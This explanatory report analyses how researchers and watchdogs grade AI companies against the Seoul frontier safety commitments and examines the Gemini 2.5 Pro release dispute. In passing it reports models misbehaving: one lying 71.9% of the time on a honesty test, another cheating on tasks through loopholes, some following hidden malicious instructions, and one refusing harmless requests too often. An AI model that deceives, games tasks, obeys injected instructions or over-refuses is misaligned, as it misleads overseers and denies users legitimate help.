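By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025. These were ten of the sixteen original signatories and two of the four that joined later, Magic and NVIDIA. Because the frameworks are public, several groups have graded their text. The grades measure how much a company has promised and how clearly, but they are only weak evidence of whether it keeps those promises.

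### Signatories without a framework

Six of the eight missing companies signed in May 2024 and had almost nine months to write a framework: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined just before the deadline.

The companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and METR does not regard IBM's governance summary as one. Samsung's on-device framework has a suitable title, but it covers models small enough to run on a phone, which are unlikely to be frontier models. Some people still count both companies as having complied, which brings the total to fourteen of twenty.

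METR counts Cohere, although Cohere does not clearly pass the same test. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR notes that it does not focus solely on catastrophic risk. Cohere and IBM therefore differ less than the count of twelve suggests. A stricter count, limited to original signatories whose frameworks set capability thresholds, would be eight of sixteen.

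The number of companies with published frameworks has barely changed since the Paris summit. An earlier copy of METR's index listed eleven, with xAI's framework still marked as a draft, and only NVIDIA has been added since. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), from November, counts "at least 12" companies, but that includes companies that had only announced frameworks.

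Six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, published a more recent list of companies without a framework. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), was revised after February 2026 and names the same six companies as METR, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. The list would not show a framework published later in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Mistral last on safety in July, but that index covers much more than frameworks, so the ranking doesn't show whether Mistral has published one.

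DeepSeek also received a failing grade in that index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but it never signed the Seoul commitments, so it has not broken them. A signatory might have a framework that the public has not seen, because companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give one to the EU's AI Office. An unpublished framework would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, which call for publication. Unless they have published since the list was revised, Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu have missed the only deadline in the commitments by well over a year.

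### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, published the first report card, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, when the deadline expired in February 2025. The tracker assessed whether each of the original sixteen signatories had published every component of what it promised. It also graded the quality of the written commitments, taking into account how the company had carried them out where there was evidence.

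Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments, naming Meta, xAI and Mistral. The companies fell short in very different ways. Meta had published a framework that the tracker's author found incomplete, xAI had published a draft, and Mistral had published nothing. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague in every framework, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

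The author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view. That is the right way to read them, because each letter grade combines completeness, quality and conduct, and readers can't tell which of the three lowered a company's grade. The grades also date from February 2025, before xAI and NVIDIA published finished frameworks and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic revised theirs. The Midas Project has since moved on to tracking changes and alleged violations on a separate dashboard called Watchtower.

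### Sixty-five criteria and twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues went into far more detail, applying 65 criteria to each of the twelve frameworks. For each of the 780 resulting judgments, they published a score, quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement. They left out model cards and research papers because these may describe something a company did only once, whereas a framework is a standing commitment.

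The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers finding what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would measure that risk. Risk treatment covers security and safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Each criterion has a seven-step scale. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% are for increasingly thorough commitments, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

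The table shows the results alongside those of METR's simpler review, which checked each framework for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and a schedule for evaluations. The METR column gives the number of elements each framework contained.

| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | Overall score | Best area | Worst area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | Governance, 49% | Analysis, 21% |
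| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | Treatment, 38% | Analysis, 28% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Governance, 38% | Identification, 17% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | Analysis, 27% | Governance, 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | Treatment, 27% | Governance, 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Treatment, 28% | Identification, 7% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Treatment, 23% | Identification, 11% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | Identification, 22% | Treatment, 5% |
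| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | Governance, 23% | Analysis, 11% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Analysis, 14% | Treatment, 8% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Governance, 18% | Identification and analysis, 7% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Treatment, 12% | Analysis, 5% |

The median score is 18%. The two reviews broadly agree on which frameworks are fuller, since the six companies with all nine of METR's elements also have the highest scores, though Amazon ties with the lowest of the six. But METR recorded only whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues also assessed how detailed and firm it was, so a framework can contain all nine elements and still score 18%.

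Some gaps are almost universal. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover unidentified kinds of risk. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own actions rather than from misuse by a person. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let external evaluators write up their findings without interference.

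Stelling and colleagues tested whether the scores were low only because the standard is impossible to meet. They combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. A framework assembled from these best practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% against a median of 20%, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 39% against 17%. The researchers suggest that companies could copy proven governance practices from banking or nuclear power, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

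The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Taking the highest of twelve judgments on each criterion also includes the graders' most generous mistakes. And 16 of the 65 top scores come from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They acknowledge that a company with weaker models may find an ambitious promise easier to publish because it is under less pressure to carry it out. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that companies have already written down everything they reasonably could.

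### How the graders scored risk tolerance

Criterion 2.1.1.1 measures whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of danger it covers. A description in words is enough, such as a scenario, a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

Meta scored 75%, the highest mark. For each kind of danger, its framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", including "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". The graders accepted these outcomes as a risk tolerance stated in words.

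Google DeepMind scored 10%. It links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the graders found no definition of those terms. Because its thresholds for misalignment are exploratory, the company writes, "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

Amazon scored 25% for what the graders treated as an implicit risk tolerance. The company wants to prevent "severe public safety risks" and describes a capability threshold for each danger. For weapons, the threshold is a model that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). The graders advised Amazon to state the maximum risk it would accept separately from its capability thresholds, ideally with a probability and a measure of the damage.

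Meta deserves the higher score because it describes harms separately from capabilities. But it doesn't state how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the risk became too great, so strictly speaking it hasn't set a maximum either, and another grader could easily have scored Meta and Amazon closer together. These graders assessed probability under a different criterion, where Meta got 10% and Amazon got 0%.

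Such judgments can decide the ranking. Under the published weights, this criterion accounts for about 2.3% of the total, so the 65-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind on it is worth about 1.5 points overall. Meta finished one point ahead. If the graders had given Google DeepMind 50% on this criterion, the two companies would have been roughly level.

### How much the scores depend on the graders

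Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, which three of the six researchers had co-written. They set the weights according to their own view of what matters. The companies' ranking depends on these choices. If governance were left out and the other three areas were weighted equally, OpenAI would move above Anthropic, and Meta and Google DeepMind would move above G42. But no company reaches 50% in any of the four areas, so reweighting the areas could not raise any company's overall score to 50%.

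The weights within each area are more questionable. A policy of halting when safeguards fall short, the core of commitment IV, counts for only 3.25% of the total, and an oversight body outside the board of directors counts for 2.5%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, before it gave up its pledge to pause unilaterally. If Anthropic had lost every point for halting and nothing else had changed, its total would have fallen by about 1.6 points, to just behind OpenAI's. For readers who consider the promise to halt the most important Seoul commitment, the score on that criterion is more informative than the total.

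Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it graded, G42's, which came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. A company that drafts its framework with a grader's help has an advantage, though G42 may have earned its marks, since it promises annual external audits and names the members of its risk committee. The 54% ceiling would also be lower without G42's marks. On the criterion for a risk committee at management level, for example, G42 scored 90% and the next best company 25%.

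One researcher scored the frameworks in three of the areas, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scoring more consistent, but the published figures are a negotiated consensus, so readers can't tell from them how much the four would have differed if each had scored alone.

Comparisons suggest that different readers can judge the same framework very differently. METR lists Google DeepMind, but not xAI, among the companies with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% on halting, the joint highest score, and Google DeepMind 10%. The results differ partly because their criterion also covers halting deployment and withdrawing a model. But xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and under the study's own rule, "may" should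 earn a lower score.

Assessors also disagree about Meta's framework. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for its security thresholds, citing the promise that access to a critical model is "strictly limited to a small number of experts". The Seoul Tracker criticized the end of the same sentence, where Meta promises protection against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It argued that this wording let Meta do whatever suited its interests.

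The graders also made small mistakes, which is unsurprising across 780 judgments of documents that keep changing. In an appendix, they praise Google DeepMind for naming three governance bodies, although they explain in the main text that the current version of its framework no longer names them. Readers can catch such mistakes because the graders published their reasoning.

### Whether the standard is fair

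The criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark. Every company scored zero on the criterion for stating a risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, for example less than a 1% chance each year of more than $500 million in damage. Airlines and reactor operators can estimate such figures from decades of accident records. A developer assessing whether its next model could help cause a pandemic has no comparable records, so a precise figure might be invented.

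That objection applies to the numbers but not to most of the governance criteria. A company doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to appoint a risk officer, give its internal auditors a role or protect staff who report a breach. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Those omissions are choices, although some companies may have better arrangements than their frameworks describe.

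The 65 criteria also don't correspond to the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text doesn't require an internal audit or a numerical risk tolerance, and under commitment VIII a company can admit that no outsider checks its compliance. A company could therefore keep every Seoul commitment and still score badly, so the median score of 18% doesn't measure the share of their promises that companies have kept.

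Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording lowers a score even when the company's practice is good. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described how it had people attack its models to look for unforeseen dangers, but it scored zero on searching for unknown risks because it doesn't promise in its framework to keep doing so. Amazon earned the best result for its security measures, 74%, with nearly three pages of detail that include the names of its encryption standards. A company with equally good security and a shorter description would have scored lower. Other graders, who also look at research and model cards, put Google DeepMind above Meta.

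Penalizing vagueness is still reasonable if a framework is meant to let outsiders hold a company to account. According to a note to Commitment II, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and nobody can do that with a threshold of "heightened risk". Loose wording matters less if a framework is mainly a working document for the company's own staff. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit that internal purpose better than public accountability. But public accountability is the relevant purpose here, because the Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks.

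The scoring can also overrate a framework, because the criteria measure whether it describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can earn a high mark for a clear threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by people who lack the expertise to do it.

### High scores and ignored frameworks

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it, because the graders assume its promises will be kept. OpenAI's framework has the second-highest total score, and the highest of any company for its standards for safeguards against misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on The Midas Project's monitoring, that classification should have triggered safeguards against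 misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher reports that two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found no ambiguity. Although the framework was comparatively detailed, OpenAI and the critics still disagreed about when it required the safeguards, and nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

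In August 2025, xAI published a finished framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in coding models, because they act on their own. xAI could also point to the words "may utilize" in its framework. Whether or not xAI broke its own rule, the joint top mark that graders gave its halting policy was a poor guide to what it did a week after publishing that policy.

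Critics could make these accusations because OpenAI and xAI had written commitments specific enough to compare with a release. Cohere's framework, which scored lowest, sets no capability thresholds, so it is much harder to catch the company breaking it. A company that wants a clean record of compliance therefore has a reason to promise less. Gallagher believes Anthropic did this when it wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI. She describes that framework as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with it because it is easy to satisfy. Stelling and colleagues graded the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive, so the highest score in their study belongs to a voluntary document that Anthropic has since replaced.

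## Scoring what companies can be seen to do

Other researchers score companies on their visible conduct instead of the wording of their frameworks. Three such projects bear on the Seoul commitments: a study of whether companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and a transparency index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They cover more than the framework gradings because they count published tests, rewards for reporting flaws and other actions. But most of their evidence comes from the companies, so companies usually get no credit for actions they don't announce.

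### Thirty questions about eight promises

In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the fifteen companies that made the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The White House text doesn't specify what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as an excerpt from the text. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. The promise on public reporting became seven indicators.

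A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it met the indicator, and otherwise got zero. The researchers used only what companies had released by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them each made all 480 judgments independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four researchers then settled the rest by discussion. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

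The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest in that area, with two of three points each. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. The low score surprised the researchers, because a company that pays for such reports has good reason to advertise it.

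Some of the figures conflict. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version gives the average as 54%, while the longer version that Wang and colleagues posted online gives 53%. Both versions give 17% for model weights in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only 17% is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got more than two points. Together they earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%. Adobe's printed score of 36.7% also looks like a mistake, since the published averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.

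The highest average score, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for having nothing to label. Companies that largely don't develop models got no similar exemption from the promise to protect model weights, although Wang and colleagues concede that it suits them badly. The scoring also leaves out contrary evidence. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

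### Which findings apply to the Seoul text

The Seoul preamble repeats only the headings of the White House promises, so a finding about those promises applies to the Seoul commitments only if a heading covers it. The findings on model weights and on rewards for reporting flaws apply, as do four of the seven indicators on public reporting: capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses. The indicators on publishing safety evaluations, protecting children and empowering trust and safety teams do not.

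Ten of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments. Their scores average 63%, so the headline figure of 53.3% understates how well Seoul signatories scored. Five of the ten (Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and NVIDIA) still scored zero on protecting weights. The study doesn't cover the other ten signatories, such as xAI and Mistral, and it doesn't test the eight numbered Seoul commitments, such as those on thresholds and halting.

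Its evidence also ends six weeks before the Paris deadline, so it misses the frameworks that several companies published then. Amazon, for example, earned only one of the three points for protecting model weights, but Stelling and colleagues later gave its framework the best mark of any company for security measures. Amazon may have improved its security in between, or it may have described measures it already had.

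### When silence counts as zero

Meta scored 20 of 30 points, with none of the three available for protecting model weights. If it had all three safeguards in place at the end of 2024 but had published nothing about them, its score would depend on how the researchers treated the missing evidence.

| Treatment of the three missing points | Calculation | Meta's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, as the study does | 20 ÷ 30 | 66.7% |
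| Treat them as unknown and leave them out | 20 ÷ 27 | 74.1% |
| Count them as practices Meta has but hasn't disclosed | 23 ÷ 30 | 76.7% |

In the last case, Meta would overtake Microsoft and tie with Google without changing its practices. If all sixteen companies had all three safeguards, the study's overall average would rise from 53.3% to 61.7%. There is no evidence that they do, but a score of zero doesn't rule it out.

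Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies might be keeping their word in private, since only the promise on public reporting required them to publish evidence. Publishing details of their security could also help a thief, and companies may not be free to reveal what they have shared with a government. The researchers argue that these were public promises by companies that claim to support transparency, and that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators on weights. This is a good argument for disclosing that an insider-threat programme exists, but not how it works.

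The Seoul text makes it easier to count silence as a failure, because a company that publishes nothing about its security would have to rely on the exceptions in commitment VII. A score of zero is therefore reasonable evidence that the company failed to be transparent, but weak evidence that anyone could steal its model.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth and latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblower protection and ties to external evaluators.

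Seven experts then graded the companies. The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Yi Zeng, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't trace a grade to particular judgments the way they can in the White House study. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the six domains.

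| Company | Seoul signatory | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | Yes |
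| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

Only one of the 37 indicators is about the Seoul commitments. Others cover military use, user privacy, whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The Seoul commitments include none of these, so the overall grade, like the framework scores, is a poor measure of compliance.

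Some findings behind the grades are more relevant. The index confirms that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies without a framework got credit in that domain for signing safety commitments, so these two may have earned credit for a promise they hadn't kept. The panel also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models being assessed. These trials are controlled experiments that test whether a model helps people cause harm.

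The finding that drew the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. It comes from comparing successive versions of their frameworks, so it is evidence about how companies plan to meet commitment IV. The panel didn't identify a case in which a company reached its limit and carried on. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Russell went further and claimed that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". A policy that permits such a release is worrying, but it doesn't show that a company plans one.

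These changes barely show in the overall scores. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64. A year later, after the company had given up its pledge to pause unilaterally, it scored 2.66. Six of the seven companies in both editions improved, and xAI fell. Small differences mean little because the indicators changed between editions, but a reader who looked only at the totals would miss the change that the panel considered most troubling.

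The panel did not treat missing disclosures consistently. When companies had published no whistleblowing policy, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. The institute left investment in the security of model weights out of the index because companies rarely disclose it, whereas the White House study scored missing evidence on weight security as zero. Leaving a subject out avoids penalizing a careful but secretive company, but it also lets companies escape scrutiny if none of them discloses anything.

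Openness can also attract criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when external testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and it admitted that testers finished only after a period of "broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. The other companies got no such recommendation, though some may do the same. OpenAI still came first in risk assessment, so its openness doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

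### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators. There are 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour, energy and water, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. Ten of the model indicators cover risks and mitigations, and another covers whether the company discloses its risk thresholds.

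The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. They published more about safety tests, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them.

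This third edition, from December 2025, is the latest. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the earlier improvement seems to have disappeared. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Stanford University (2025) gives the same caution about the comparison. The researchers also scored xAI, one of the two lowest scorers, for the first time.

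Wan and colleagues report lower scores for six companies they had also scored the year before: Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder indicators could explain part of this decline, but some of it is real, because some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the top three scorers.

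The earlier 21-point rise is even better evidence that the index measures what companies disclose. For the 2023 edition, researchers searched for public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company revealed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures earned about half of their points. Several companies gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data. Much of the rise therefore came from companies describing existing practices for the first time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) tells Brazilian business readers that a model can perform well while its developer reveals little, and vice versa.

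### Where the rankings disagree

The table compares these results with the framework scores from Stelling and colleagues. It shows only the group Wan and colleagues assigned to most companies in the transparency index.

| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency (Wan and colleagues) | Safety (Future of Life Institute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
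| Anthropic | 34% | 80.0% | Middle | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83.3% | Middle | C |
| Google | 20% | 76.7% | Middle | C |
| Meta | 21% | 66.7% | Middle | D+ |
| IBM | – | 53.3% | Top (95) | – |
| xAI | 16% | – | Bottom (14) | F |
| DeepSeek | – | – | Middle | F |
| Mistral | – | – | Bottom | F |

IBM discloses more than any other company about how it builds and distributes its models, and answers almost every question about its data and electricity. But METR counts it among the Seoul signatories without a framework for severe risks, which would set a limit on the danger it will accept. IBM also scored zero on protecting its model weights.

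OpenAI leads Anthropic by one point out of 30 on the White House promises. That gap is too small to mean much, because the two scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of their judgments. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses nearly everything OpenAI discloses, plus information OpenAI doesn't. Of the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

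Poor disclosure doesn't always mean a badly behaved model. Alibaba Cloud failed on risk assessment in the AI Safety Index but got a better grade than Meta for current harms, partly because its models did better than the reviewers expected on safety benchmarks. Direct tests like these don't depend on what a company publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the start-up Gray Swan now runs 17 such benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, following them in 2.3% of cases, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to cheat on tasks 62.8% of the time. These results are better evidence of a model's safety than a disclosure score, but they don't show whether Google followed its own framework before releasing either model.

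The rankings aren't fully independent, so where they agree, they only partly corroborate one another. The Future of Life Institute took its criteria for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, which produced the framework scores. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study's method came from the index. All the rankings also depend heavily on company statements that the graders can't check.

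### Objections and interests

Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open models. It argued that businesses can download its models and add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models keeps a few companies from deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to tests of how a model behaves before a customer has adapted it, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework. IBM also releases open models, and it topped the transparency index. Wan and colleagues didn't list Mistral among the developers whose flagship models were open in 2025.

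The graders have views and interests of their own. Axios pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Krueger called their lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in his statement for the institute. Another panel member, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the index includes an indicator on how companies engage with such laws. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. A strong opinion isn't a conflict in that sense, but because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell how much a more sceptical panel's grades would have differed.

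Wan and colleagues openly treat transparency as a public good. They also disclose that Klyman joined Google, one of the companies they scored, in October 2025, after the scores were final. Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create reputational pressure, and Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. Wan and colleagues suspect that such pressure has limits, since five large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all landed in the middle of their index, perhaps because they want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one. The pressure seems even weaker at the bottom, where xAI answered the institute's previous surveys but not this one.

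## One release checked against the text: Gemini 2.5 Pro

An index averages many promises, so it rarely shows whether a company did a particular thing by a particular date, but a single release can. The best-documented dispute over one release concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Five months later, 60 parliamentarians from across the United Kingdom accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

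The commitments plainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. They apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Google advertised that this model beat its rivals "by meaningful margins". According to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, the model also led a public leaderboard on which users choose between two anonymous answers, with 1437 points against 1406 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### What Google published, and when

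| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, free to use, with no safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells reporters that it tested the model internally before release and that model cards are "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini explains that there is no card because the release is "experimental" |
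| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first model card, which doesn't mention external testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds results on dangerous capabilities and mentions external testers, without naming them |
| 27 June | 94 | Google updates the card for the model's general release |
| 29 August | 157 | Press reports carry Google's confirmation that UK AISI tested the model |

Accounts of the delay differ because they measure different things. TIME reported that Google published no detailed information on safety tests for over a month, which is correct if one counts to the update of 28 April. The parliamentarians' open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dates the first card to "a month later", which overstates the delay by about nine days. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) puts the delay at three weeks, which is almost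 exactly right.

Some reports also misdate the promise. TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both place the Seoul summit in February 2024. It took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, as the declaration reproduced by the Australian Government shows, so Google had been a signatory for ten months when it released the model.

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), had seven numbered pages. Its safety figures were five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results, and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

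Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He wrote on X that the missing results suggested Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release, and still hadn't. He said a more innocent explanation was that Google had finished the tests but now withheld results until a model was available to all users.

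The update of 28 April was much fuller, at 17 pages. The version of 9 May, also published as Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), gives results for four kinds of danger: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deception by the model. Google found that the model had reached none of the Critical Capability Levels in its framework. But the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level in the next few months. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on its safeguards.

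So the information missing from the first card included a warning. The later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), shows why Google took the warning seriously. The March version solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set of cybersecurity tests, and a later version solved 6. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of up to 50 attempts succeeded, so the two extra successes may be partly due to luck. Google concluded that the later version hadn't reached the critical level either.

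### The open letter

PauseAI UK, an activist group, organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed members of Parliament asking them to sign. The letter had 60 signatories when it was published and now has 63. Of these, 14 sit in the House of Commons, 22 are peers or bishops, and 27 belong to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

They addressed the letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. They mainly objected that Google had released the model without the transparency that commitment VIII requires, which they called "a troubling breach of trust". They also quoted commitment I, on assessing models before deployment with input from outside evaluators, and the general promise of public transparency in commitment VII. PauseAI's accompanying background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety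 Commitments*, concludes that Google violated the spirit of commitment I and explicitly violated commitment VIII.

The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each release, and to say exactly when they tested it.

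Several signatories added their own statements. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treat such commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, wanted to know the timeline and the testers' identities. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback on when the brakes fail. He also asked how much of Google's investment goes into public safety and how much into computing power.

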